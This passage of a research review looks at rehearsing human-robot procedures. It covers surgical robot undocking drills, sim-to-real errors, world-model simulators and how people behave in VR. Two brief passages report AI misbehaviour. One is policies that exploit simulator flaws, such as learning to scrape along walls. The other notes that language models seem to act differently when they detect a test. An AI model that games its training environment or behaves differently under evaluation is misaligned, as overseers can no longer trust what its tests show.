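Real equipment also produced effects that the planners had not expected. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated cardiac arrests in Dresden operating theatres with two kinds of robot. In six of nine drills with Medtronic's Hugo, something touched the robot's contact strips during undocking and set off a loud alarm while the team needed to hear one another.

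Undocking took about 41 seconds with Hugo and 21 with the da Vinci Xi, but the average time to the first chest compression was similar, at 43 seconds with Hugo and 48 with the Xi. This is partly because in five of the nine Hugo drills, someone began compressions before undocking was complete. With Hugo, the sterile nurse removed three of the four arms, so the bedside assistant had only one to remove and was free sooner.

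The drills revealed a faster sequence but could not show that it would be safe. Hübler and colleagues advise against making this shortcut the rule, even though all the instruments were out of the mannequin each time. In a real emergency, somebody might start compressions with an instrument still inside the patient, and it is easier to check that a robot is fully detached than that every instrument is out.

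Recovery after an interruption remains largely untested. The Danish drills ended when the team had controlled the bleeding or was ready to open the abdomen, and the Dresden drills ended when the mannequin's circulation returned. Neither set of drills tested how a team would dock the robot again and resume the operation after a false alarm.

### Better procedure or more practice?

The same team repeated the emergency over about seven months while its roles, leadership, knowledge and room layout all changed, so Zattoni and colleagues' 55.2% figure does not measure how much the procedure improved. The researchers wrote the hospital's protocol only at the end of the training, so it can't have caused the earlier improvement. Clearer roles and a better layout may have helped a great deal, or the team may just have become better at the drill through repetition.

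A hospital that only wants its current team to be faster may not need to know what caused the speedup, but anyone who hands the procedure to a new team does, because the new team gets the role cards and the room layout but none of the practice.

*Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019) has the same difficulty. The researchers tested 21 gynaecological surgeons and trainees, taught them the procedure and tested them again four weeks later. The average time from recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen fell from 139 to 89 seconds. The median number of critical actions rose from four to five out of seven, so the typical participant still missed two. The researchers used two different cases in random order, which guards against one being easier. But there was no control group, the participants knew that speed mattered, and the only grader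 knew which test came before the training and which came after.

The test also did not involve a whole real team, since actors played the nurses, the anaesthetist and the assistant, and were told to follow the surgeon's commands. They had some of the drawbacks of the simulated partners in Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR, because a colleague who always does as told will not reveal a conflict over who does what. The choice of actor for the assistant also changed the procedure, since most of the senior surgeons said they would have told a trainee surgeon in that role to start opening the abdomen earlier.

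The Dresden drills show more clearly when the improvement happened. Six teams each ran a drill, had a debriefing with a new emergency flowchart, and ran a second drill the same day. An unannounced third drill followed three to five months later, with the teams reshuffled.

| | First drill | Second drill | Third drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to first chest compression | 58 s | 47 s | 32 s |
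| Average time to start undocking | 19 s | 13 s | 7 s |
| Average time spent undocking | 30 s | 30 s | 33 s |
| Flowchart items completed, out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The time to the first compression fell by 11 seconds between the first and second drills, when the flowchart was introduced. It fell by another 15 seconds between the second and third, with the same flowchart. The difference is larger in the medians, which fell by 4 seconds and then 13.5. Hübler and colleagues accept that repetition and the clinical experience people gained between drills may explain part of the improvement. A second debriefing may also have helped.

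The teams started undocking sooner, although the undocking itself did not get faster. They also became better at announcing the emergency and turning on the lights. They seem to have learned to recognise the emergency and organise their response more quickly, and a clear procedure and practice could both have contributed.

In principle, comparing different teams avoids the problem of repetition. In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions*, Bludevich, Fernando and colleagues (2024) studied six teams of six people responding to a cut pulmonary artery in a model with a pig's heart and lungs. Two teams had no training in the new emergency checklists. Two practised in a simulation centre, and two watched and discussed video clips for about an hour. The trained teams also had the checklists in the room.

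The untrained teams completed an average of 90% of the 25 critical steps, and the trained teams 99% (p = 0.08). The researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual, 0.10, because they had so few teams. None of the differences in time was significant. The video-trained teams completed 98% of the steps without practising in the simulation centre, so knowing the procedure may help even without rehearsal.

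However, each pair of teams shared one surgeon, so the study also compares three surgeons. One untrained team accounted for four of the six steps missed by all the teams. The other untrained team, whose staff had experience of chest surgery, missed only one, as did one of the trained teams.

The time taken to remove the instruments would be a misleading pass mark, because the team that missed four steps, the worst performance of the six, was also the fastest. It removed them in 89 seconds, while the other five teams took between 227 and 266. But it did not keep pressing on the bleeding during the removal, and people got in the surgical team's way while the robot was being moved.

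An experiment to separate the effects of practice and procedure would give some teams the new procedure and others the old one, with the same amount of practice for each. Krog and colleagues mention an earlier study that comes fairly close. Two teams each did two simulations, and one team learned an undocking protocol between the simulations. Both teams improved in skills such as communication and leadership, but the team with the protocol scored higher. We would expect this result if practice and procedure both help, but with only one team in each group, the difference in scores could just as well reflect the people involved.

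Another approach is to look for faults that recur with different people. *Use of In-Situ Simulation Based Clinical Systems Test of Thoracic Robotic Surgery*, an earlier paper on the chest-surgery drills, treats them as a test of the hospital's system. The 2022 paper lists 28 hidden safety threats, ranked by a risk score. Of the nine with the highest priority, seven came up repeatedly. If several teams trip over the same cable, the problem is probably where the cable is rather than one team's clumsiness. Recurring faults like this are a reason to change the procedure or the room, even when it isn't clear how much faster anyone would work as a result.

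### What an expert panel could agree on

Comparing an old procedure with a new one requires defining the new one first. Ryan and colleagues tried to do this with a Delphi study, in which experts vote anonymously on statements over several rounds and researchers revise the wording between rounds. The panel had 52 members from ten countries, 29 of them in the UK. It consisted of 28 surgeons, 16 first assistants, five surgical care practitioners, two anaesthetists and one industry representative. About two-thirds of the members had been through at least one emergency undocking.

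After four rounds, 37 statements had passed the 80% agreement threshold, nine of them unanimously. The surgeon declares the emergency aloud, and the others acknowledge it and stop all non-essential work. If an arm is controlling the bleeding, the surgeon says which one, and the team repeats it back. That arm stays in place until someone controls the bleeding another way, through a port or an open incision.

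If the bleeding is out of control, the team removes the instruments as soon as the surgeon gives the instruction, then detaches the arms and moves the cart away. A suitably trained assistant may open and pack the abdomen before the surgeon has scrubbed, and the surgeon may use a quick antiseptic wash instead of a full scrub.

The panel disagreed about several details:

- Only 67% accepted that the team should insert an extra port before removing the arm that controls the bleeding. Some pointed out that an existing port would do, and others that surgeons usually open the patient instead.
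- About 71% wanted the arms detached one at a time. A new version, which allowed staff to detach them simultaneously if enough trained people were present, reached 97.5%.
- The statement that the surgeon should stop operating once the decision to undock is made, even if the bleeding continues, passed with 83%, the lowest agreement of the 37.
- A minority objected to calling the undocking itself "uncontrolled", since it should be systematic however urgent the emergency. The final definition asks the team to follow basic instrument safety steps where possible.

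The vote also did not settle the order of the steps or who does what at the bedside, both of which caused trouble in the drills. Lack of task sequence was the most common error in Zattoni and colleagues' study, but Ryan and colleagues put the agreed steps in order themselves, without a panel vote. Three statements on bedside roles reached the threshold, but the researchers postponed them because some members objected to tying roles to fixed positions. Nobody on the panel gave scrub or circulating nurse as their main role, although these nurses would have to prepare the tray and move the cart.

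The missing perspectives may have affected the panel's view of who can declare an emergency. All 42 panellists who voted on it agreed that the surgeon should do so, and nearly all agreed that the bedside team should wait for the surgeon's explicit instruction before removing instruments. But the anaesthetist may notice a cardiac arrest first, while the surgeon is absorbed in the console view. Büdeyri and colleagues describe another hospital's protocol in which the anaesthetist can also call "Emergency undock" for a heart or airway problem. With practice, that hospital cut its undocking time from three minutes to 40 seconds. A drill in which the surgeon fails to hear the anaesthetist would show whether the panel's rule leaves everyone waiting, as in the bracket handover.

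Ryan and colleagues stress that nobody has tested their framework in use, and propose a randomised trial with about 28 teams in each group. One group would receive the framework with a briefing and a walkthrough, and the other would follow its usual procedure. The trial would be far larger than the existing studies, but it could not separate the effect of the framework from the effect of rehearsal, because only one group would get a walkthrough. Giving the other group an equally long walkthrough of its own procedure would separate the two effects.

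### Did real emergencies go better afterwards?

None of the drill studies measured how the teams later handled real emergencies. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) identifies only one source with data on patients, a conference abstract from 2015. Eight surgeons took part in simulation drills, and just under 1% of the next 208 robotic operations were converted to open surgery. Other specialties at the hospital, which had started without simulation, had conversion and complication rates above 8%. But they performed different operations, and the abstract doesn't clearly state how many. It also doesn't show whether the drilled teams were any better at an emergency undocking.

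Evidence is lacking partly because these emergencies are rare. Bludevich and colleagues cite a US database in which surgeons converted 6% of robotic lung operations to open surgery. About 18% of those conversions were emergencies, or roughly one per 100 operations. The drills are also hard to run in large numbers. AUANews, a urology news site, notes that even an hour's drill needs a free operating theatre and staff from several professions during working hours.

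Ryan and colleagues propose that 20 hospitals record every emergency undocking for two years. The hospitals would perform about 16,000 robotic operations, with 16 emergencies if the rate is 0.1% and 160 if it is 1%. The researchers expect this to be enough to show where teams depart from the procedure and which equipment fails, but not whether more patients survive.

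## Errors in simulated physics, sensing and timing

A surgical drill uses the real robot, so the cart has its real weight and the alarm sounds when someone touches the wrong strip. A simulated robot has only the properties that its builders gave it or that a program learned from data. If the simulated gripper holds better or the simulated scanner reacts faster than the real one, a joint procedure can succeed in simulation and then fail in the factory, even if everyone behaves exactly the same way.

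### A handover tested in simulation and with 30 people

Few comparisons between simulated and real robots include a human partner. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) reports one such comparison, for a robot arm that hands household objects to a person. In simulation, the arm delivered 16 kinds of object to a motionless model of a hand. A real arm of the same type then handed objects to 30 volunteers. The researchers compared four methods of choosing how the robot grips and presents the object, with 150 real handovers for each.

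| Method | Success in simulation | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% |

Contact-Handover fell from second place to last. It predicts where people will touch an object and is designed to keep the gripper away from those places. In simulation, it received the object's exact shape. Zhang and colleagues think that on the real robot, sensor noise and camera calibration errors made its predictions less accurate, so the gripper sometimes covered the part the person wanted to hold. If they are right, a sensing error led to contention for the object.

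Only ten successes separate the best and worst of the lower three methods, so their order is uncertain. Contact-Handover did worse with people than in simulation while the other three did better, and this difference is more informative than the ranking. The other three probably improved partly because volunteers turned their wrists to suit the robot, which the model hand could not do.

The simulator also left out most of the physics of holding an object. It checked whether the object fitted between the robot's fingers, then fixed it rigidly to the gripper. A heavy object held by one corner was as secure as a light one held in the middle. Weight caused more drops with real objects.

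This simplification could hide several faults in the bracket handover. A two-kilogram bracket might tilt in the gripper when the worker touches it, and the wrist sensor might register the tilt as a pull. A gripper with too little friction could drop the bracket before the worker is supporting its weight. A rubber hose would stretch before passing on a firm pull, so the light would turn green later than with steel.

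The real handovers also took 3.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than the simulated ones. The simulation timed only the robot's planning and movement, while the real times included people looking at the object, turning their wrist and closing their hand. A deadline based on the simulated times would leave people no time for these steps.

### What a realistic image leaves out

A simulator can draw a steel bracket perfectly and still get its friction wrong, because a photograph does not show how slippery the bracket is. Li, Hsu and colleagues had to fill in many such values when they built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They chose friction according to an object's material and looked up typical densities with Google or GPT-4.

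A simulated robot can move incorrectly even when the scene looks convincing. When Li and colleagues copied the real controller's settings directly into the simulation, the simulated arm did not follow the real arm's path accurately, and it missed a drinks can when it replayed commands that had worked on the real robot. The error became visible only when the researchers compared the simulated and real movements.

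Appearance still matters, because many policies choose their actions from camera images. One policy never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its default colours, but succeeded in 29% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. Realistic images can therefore remove one source of error, but they don't show that the simulated forces or delays are right.

### A delay of 0.15 seconds

The effect of a timing error is easier to calculate. Some robots that work near people use speed and separation monitoring: sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot stops before that distance gets too short. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain how to calculate it under the specification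 ISO/TS 15066. If the speeds before braking are constant, the formula is:

S = v_H × (T_R + T_S) + v_R × T_R + B + C + Z

Here v_H is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_R is the robot's speed towards the person. T_R is the system's reaction time before the robot starts to brake, T_S is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is how far it travels while stopping. C and Z are fixed allowances. C covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z covers uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot.

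Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1.0 m/s. Once it starts braking, the robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. Its reaction time is 0.10 seconds in the simulator but 0.25 seconds in the real system.

| Part of the distance | Simulated delay, 0.10 s | Real delay, 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 0.88 m |
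| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.25 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total before fixed allowances | 0.89 m | 1.28 m |

If the designer sets the robot to react at 0.89 metres, it stops just in time in the simulation. On the factory floor, only 0.24 metres are left when it begins to brake. If it slows down evenly, it hits the person about a tenth of a second later, while still moving at 0.67 m/s. (The fixed allowances would add some distance, but they are there to cover other errors.)

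In this example, each extra hundredth of a second of delay adds 2.6 centimetres to the required distance. The 0.15-second error lasts four or five frames of ordinary video, so someone watching the simulation would be unlikely to notice it.

The formula's reliability depends on the edition of the standard it comes from, so a designer should take the required terms and allowances from the standards now in force. BSI's *Robotics* (2025) is the British version of the current international standard for robot cells, which replaced the 2011 edition.

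### Noise, slipping wheels and slow computers

A mobile robot at TU Wien shows how several of these errors can occur in one system. It brings objects to people in virtual reality, so that they can touch a real surface where they see a virtual one. They cannot see the robot because they are wearing headsets. In *Safety for mobile encountered-type haptic devices in large-scale virtual reality*, Mortezapoor, Ghazanfari and colleagues tested the robot's safety behaviours by simulating both the robot and a person.

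When the robot could neither move out of the way nor warn the simulated person, the two collided 70 times in about 96 minutes. They never collided when the robot could do both, but this result depended on the simulated person always stopping within a second of a warning.

The researchers also added errors to the position data, including jumps of up to a metre. Some logs then recorded collisions, but the saved images showed that none had happened. The test program had used the faulty positions to judge whether the robot and the person had touched. The same mistake could presumably hide a real collision, so the program that scores a rehearsal should use the true positions in the simulation.

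Another limit of the test was that the added errors did not affect the laser scanner the robot uses to avoid obstacles. Mortezapoor and colleagues note that disrupting the robot's own localisation would require a different test. A worker who blocks a camera's view of a colleague would create a similar problem, since the robot would lack the data it needs to avoid the colleague.

The real robot's wheels occasionally slipped, which the simulation did not reproduce, and the robot started and stopped slightly differently than in simulation. Its computer was also weaker than the one used for the simulation, which could slow its reactions.

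A complex physics simulation may run slower than real time, which can cause timing errors. If it runs at half speed while the simulated person keeps walking at 1.2 m/s in real time, the robot in effect faces someone walking at 2.4 m/s. The researchers avoided this by adjusting the person's pace to the speed of the simulation.

### Measuring agreement with reality

Researchers usually check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on the real robot, then comparing success rates. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely the paired rates follow a rising straight line, with 1 meaning an exact fit.

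The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced, measures how serious a simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, researchers find the other policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and record the largest difference in real-world performance among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 means the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

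Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real attempts, and that three simulators give these results:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Pearson *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 80% | 70% | 30% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 60% | 65% | 20% | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Simulator 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Simulator 3 | 98% | 88% | 48% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Simulator 1 swaps A and B, which are 10 points apart in reality. The largest violation is 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which are 40 points apart, so its MMRV is four times as high. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.5 for both simulators.

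Simulator 3 gets a perfect score on both measures, although it adds 18 percentage points to every success rate. A factory that requires 95% success would accept policy A and then find that it fails one time in five. Both measures test relative validity, but setting a pass mark or a safety distance requires absolute validity.

Pearson correlation and MMRV can also mislead when the policies are about equally good. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation is unstable in this case. The averages for the four handover methods give a correlation of only about 0.41, but an MMRV of about 0.04, which looks excellent. The MMRV is low mainly because the three methods ranked in the wrong order were within seven points of one another in reality.

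In 2024, SIMPLER showed that simulation could rank policies trained on real data fairly well. Across six policies and three types of task on a Google robot, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.92, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) was 0.06. A common shortcut, measuring how closely a policy's actions match recorded ones, did far worse, with a correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.38. Li and colleagues intended the simulations to help developers compare policies, not to replace real tests. Most of the objects were rigid, which makes them easier to simulate.

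Some later simulators agree with reality even better. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, ranked three types of policy correctly on two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Its simulated success rates were still equal to or lower than the real ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91, more than 0.59 higher than PolaRiS, another recent simulator, achieved with the same policies and protocol. Because simulators can differ this much, a good result for one is little reason to trust another.

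### Video models as simulators

A learned video model, often called a world model, is a neural network that takes camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy plans the next movements from these images, and the cycle repeats. The model does not need equations for friction or detailed 3D models of objects.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared predictions from Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo, with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight policies and five tasks for a two-armed robot. Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. It also predicted which changes to a scene would reduce success most. For example, giving the robot an unfamiliar object to pick up reduced success more than placing a soft toy nearby.

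The videos look realistic, but contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In one video, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Each run also lasts only eight seconds. In the bracket handover, the robot waits up to ten seconds for the worker to touch the bracket, so a run would be too short to cover the full wait.

Learned models might help most with materials that are hard to describe in equations. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) includes tasks such as routing a rope and sweeping a pile. It found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance, although the success rates were biased. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 on contact-heavy tasks. Other models it tested reproduced only a narrow range of failures.

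No single correction would fix the predicted success rates, because the errors go in both directions. Veo's predictions were too low, but both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were in reality. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) sometimes showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. This error is especially dangerous in a rehearsal, because it hides the failures the designer is looking for.

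How researchers obtained a high correlation also matters. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six. In the second study, the model received only the first image and the complete sequence of the policy's actions, so the policy never reacted to the generated images. This method would not work for the bracket handover, where the robot and the worker each respond to the other's actions.

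Combining tasks can also raise the correlation. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlation over 16 combinations of training method and task. A simulator can score well on such a measure partly by reflecting which tasks are harder, even if it is poor at comparing policies on the same task.

The test set-up can greatly affect how closely a model appears to match a conventional simulator. Two studies compared the same two models with a simulator called RoboTwin. *BWM* (2026), which used five versions of one policy with different levels of ability, reports correlations of 0.986 for a model called Ctrl-World and 0.978 for BWM itself. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used another set of policies and calculated the correlation separately for each task, reports only 0.17 and 0.04. Random variation alone does not explain the low figures, because two sets of runs in RoboTwin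 agreed with each other at 0.94. Differences in how the researchers adapted the models may have contributed.

### Wrong failures behind the right success rate

According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model used for testing must produce plausible images and also preserve the policies' ranking, success rates and risks. *WorldFailBench* examines the risks through how, when and under what conditions a policy fails.

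DW05, the best of the seven models at comparing success rates on RoboTwin, had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference runs. The correlation dropped to 0.05 when the researchers compared the stages at which policies failed. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference runs. In runs simulated by a model called DreamDojo, the figure was 6% and most failures came later, when the robot was placing a block, so a designer relying on DreamDojo would improve the wrong step.

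The models also missed sudden drops in performance. In one test, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no difference, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

Across 60 pairs of similar scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the change in success. This may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with a large difference in the reference simulator. A model that predicted an equally steep drop in success, but at a slightly different angle, would also count as understating the change. That error would still matter to a designer who uses the model to decide how far a part can be turned before the robot stops handling it reliably.

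Nearly all this evidence comes from tasks a robot does without a worker, such as picking up cans, packing fruit, routing rope and sorting blocks. In *H2RBench*, people only provide demonstrations for training. In the Veo project, the tasks used to measure agreement involved objects on a table, and a human hand appeared only in separate safety tests. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched the hand. The researchers then saw the same behaviour with a real robot and props. This is a useful warning about the policy, but a prop cannot pull away, so the test does not show how a real person would respond.

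*R2HandoverSim* compared a simulation with real people, but its simulated hand never moved, and HARP-Bench's trials with real people mainly tested training. The high correlations for robots working alone are therefore weak evidence about joint procedures, even for the parts that depend on the machine.

### Policies that exploit a simulator's errors

A simulator's errors are more serious when a policy learns in it, because training rewards whatever succeeds there, whether or not it would work in reality. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on indoor navigation noting that policies trained in simulation may exploit its imperfections. For example, if a simulated robot slides along walls when it hits them, the policy may learn to steer by scraping along them. A real robot that did this could damage itself or get stuck.

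The rigid grip in *R2HandoverSim* would create a similar opportunity. Training there would not favor a secure grasp over a weak one, because neither could slip. A policy might learn to hold a bracket by its edge, leaving more room for the worker's hand, and score very well in simulation but fail to hold a real steel bracket.

Even a policy trained only on real data can benefit from a simulator's errors by chance. If developers test 50 versions in a simulator and choose the best, they favour versions whose weaknesses don't appear there. Testing the chosen version in a second simulator with different contact physics would help expose those weaknesses, and a few real runs would help more.

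An agent that recognised a simulation might also behave differently in it, as some language models appear to do when they detect a test. None of the robot studies described here shows an embodied agent doing this. A simulation can affect a policy that doesn't recognise it, for example when the policy fails because the simulated arm is the wrong colour.

### Making a rehearsal less dependent on the simulator

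One remedy is to randomise the values that nobody knows exactly, such as friction, weight and delay. In the separation example, reaction times from 0.05 to 0.30 seconds give required distances from 0.76 to 1.41 metres. The designer can then see that 0.89 metres is safe only if the system reacts within 0.10 seconds. Randomising works only if the range includes the real value and the designer looks at the worst plausible result instead of the average.

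Randomising is less useful for predicting a success rate. SIMPLER averaged results over scenes with varied backgrounds, lighting and textures. The correlation with real results was 0.78, compared with 0.92 when the scenes looked as much like the real ones as possible.

Calibration uses recordings of the real machine to correct the simulated one. Li and colleagues replayed real commands in simulation, measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the real gripper's path, and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping to reduce the error. On the can task, the calibrated arm gave an MMRV of 0.03, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for two less accurate settings. But a simulated arm calibrated only on free movement may still respond wrongly when a worker pulls on the bracket. Calibrating for this would require recordings of the forces during real handovers, including failed ones.

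Designers can also replace parts of the simulation with real equipment, an approach called hardware in the loop. Mortezapoor and colleagues recommend testing the real robot with a simulated person after a full simulation. These tests can reveal slipping wheels, poor wireless connections and reflective surfaces that confuse the sensors. The group is also testing a small mobile robot that carries a mannequin along the recorded path of a real person. People should share the space with the robot only after such tests.

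For the separation example, the designers could connect the real scanner and controller to the simulated arm, move a dummy into the scanner's view and measure how long the controller takes to send the brake command. They should repeat this with the controller under its normal workload, because an average measured on an idle controller could hide the slow reactions that matter most. They would also need to measure the real arm's stopping time and distance while it carries the two-kilogram bracket, since an empty arm may stop sooner.

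## How people behave differently in a simulator

A simulator with the right friction, sensors and delays can still give misleading results, because people in it may not behave as they would beside the real machine. A worker in a headset knows that the virtual arm cannot hurt anyone and that researchers are watching. Knowing this can affect how fast the worker responds, how close they stand to the arm and what they notice.

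### Causes and likely directions

The table lists the main causes. Some of the directions come from experiments described below, and others are informed guesses.

| Cause | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| No danger of injury | People dodge a threatening movement less than they would in reality. They may also respond more slowly, because nothing is at stake. |
| Expectation that something will go wrong | People watch for the fault and respond faster than on an ordinary working day. |
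| Novelty | People are slower and clumsier at first, and may look at the scenery instead of the robot. |
| Missing touch | Grasping takes longer and is less certain, while faults that involve weight or force never appear. |
| Narrower field of view | People notice an arm approaching from the side later than they would in the factory. |
| Discomfort, such as nausea | People move their heads less and make more mistakes. If the worst affected drop out, the remaining results look too good. |
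| Little physical effort | People walk around more readily than they would on foot. |
| Participants who are not the future staff | Students may respond faster than older workers, but they lack the workers' skills and habits. |

These effects can shift behavior in opposite directions, and designers have no reason to expect them to cancel out. In the bracket handover, a volunteer who expects a fault might touch the bracket half a second too early, while one struggling with the controller might touch it a second too late. The average timing could match the factory's by luck, then stop matching when the designers change the headset.

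### What a comparison has to include

A small experiment can easily miss a large difference between a simulator and reality, so finding no statistically significant difference does not establish absolute validity. To test for relative validity, researchers must try at least two versions of something, such as two warning lights, in both settings. Many published comparisons test only one version, so they can show that a simulator lacks absolute validity but not whether it would rank two designs correctly.

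### How close people let a robot come

In several experiments, people kept a virtual robot farther away than a real one, even though a virtual robot cannot hurt them.

In *Personal Space for Avatar Communication in Real and Virtual Environments*, Ogi, Sheng and Kida (2025) tested nine graduate students with Pepper, a humanoid robot 121 centimetres tall, and with a virtual copy of the same height. The robot started four metres away and moved forward gradually until the student felt uncomfortable and asked for it to stop. The students kept the virtual robot significantly farther away. They also had a more negative impression of it, which Ogi and colleagues suggest is why they kept it at a greater distance.

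*Comparing human-robot proxemics between virtual reality and the real world* (Li, 2018) also used a real and a virtual Pepper, and found that people preferred different distances from each. They preferred to be closer to the real robot and found the virtual one more discomforting, according to *Paper Accepted into HRI19*, a co-author's summary of the later conference paper.

In *Assessing perceived discomfort and proxemic behavior*, 32 people met a real humanoid robot and an augmented-reality version of the same size, which a display added to their view of the real room. They kept farther away from the augmented-reality robot but reported no more discomfort with it, so discomfort may not fully explain the extra distance. People may also misjudge distances to virtual objects.

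If people stand farther from a virtual arm than from a real one, a rehearsal of work at a shared workstation will have fewer conflicts over space than the factory will. However, these experiments measured when a person with nothing else to do became uncomfortable, and a worker who has to reach a bracket cannot choose the distance as freely.

### A robot that lunges at someone's head

Researchers cannot ethically make a real industrial robot attack a volunteer, but virtual reality seems to let them simulate the attack. Oyekan, Hutabarat and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of virtual environments in developing collaborative strategies*, built a virtual copy of a workshop with an ABB industrial arm. The arm moved smoothly and predictably while participants handed it a box about four times, then suddenly lunged at their foreheads.

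The researchers recorded the movements of 31 people and had usable data for 22. Judging from replays, they rated the reaction as low (little or no movement) for 14 people, medium for four and high for four. In one run, they estimated that a real arm would have hit the person's head with a force of 24 kilonewtons, which could have been fatal.

The experiment had no real robot for comparison, so it cannot show whether people react less to a virtual attack than to a real one. Some participants may not have had time to move. Others said they did not feel fully immersed because the robot made no sound and the controller did not vibrate when the robot hit them. Some first-time users were so distracted by the virtual surroundings that they did not notice the lunge begin.

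Oyekan and colleagues conclude that the virtual environment could be used instead of a real one to collect data on such reactions. They base this partly on a survey in which 22 other participants said whether they would have reacted the same way to a real robot. One answered no, adding that with enough time they would have stepped back. The researchers count this as closer to a yes because the person would have reacted to a real robot. But the question was whether the reactions would be the same, and this participant seems to have been describing a difference.

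The experiment therefore shows neither absolute nor relative validity. A designer could still use such a test to find out whether people notice an unexpected movement at all, but should not use the proportion who dodge to estimate how many would dodge in the factory.

### Similar scores, different strategies

Comparisons of whole tasks look more encouraging at first. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half walked through the real buildings, and half did the same job in a screen-based copy. When a robot detected a hacker, it sent an alert, and the person had to get there in time. The servers also heated up and needed regular venting, which people could do from a monitoring room unless the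 temperature passed 80°C.

In the third round, the average score for protecting the servers from hackers was 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 on screen. Neither this score, trust in the robots, nor awareness of the situation differed significantly between the two settings. But with only 14 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from about 0.03 lower on screen to 0.09 higher, so the scores could agree closely or differ enough to matter to a designer.

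People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while those in the simulation more often patrolled between the server rooms and tried to predict where the next hacker would appear. The simulation group also reported more mental demand and less physical demand. The researchers who identified these strategies from interviews knew which group each person was in, which could have influenced their interpretation.

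Because the two groups used different strategies, someone designing the joint procedure from the simulation might conclude that people need a good map and alerts they can use while moving. In the real buildings, the displays in the monitoring room would matter more. The designer could not learn this from the two groups' scores.

The researchers measured each participant's walking pace over six metres and set the simulated pace to the same value, but several participants complained that they moved too slowly in the simulator. Normal walking speed may feel slow to someone sitting at a screen and pressing a key.

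Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024), in *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, looked directly for differences in strategy. They asked 29 people to build block structures together with a robot arm, either in the laboratory or in a web browser. Dragging a block with a mouse was faster than placing a real one, so they added a traffic light that showed participants when to pick up the next block. They adjusted the delay so that people worked at the same speed relative to the robot in both settings.

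In the second task, nearly everyone in both groups built the structure layer by layer. The first task involved two substructures and produced more variety:

| Strategy in the first task | Laboratory | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Front part first | 7 | 4 |
| Rear part first | 4 | 6 |
| Alternating between the two | 2 | 6 |

Both groups used all of the strategies, so Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the strategies were consistent. However, the most common strategy in the laboratory was the least common in the browser. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.23, so the difference may well be due to chance. The experiment is too small to show that the simulation preserves the strategies' order of popularity. It also can't establish absolute validity for working times, because the researchers equalised them. They acknowledge that their questionnaires on safety and workload can't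 prove that people experienced the two settings identically.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Dallas and colleagues describe one on an assembly line, where people completed more tasks with the real robot than with a virtual version and felt a greater need to adapt to it. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme found no significant difference in trust or engagement when people met a museum robot in person, in virtual reality or on a screen. A preliminary test of the workstation in *Virtual Reality for Safe Integration of Collaborative Robots* found good validity for the worker's posture, despite the differences in execution time and mental load. A designer might therefore rely on that simulator to check whether the worker has to stoop, but not to set a timeout.

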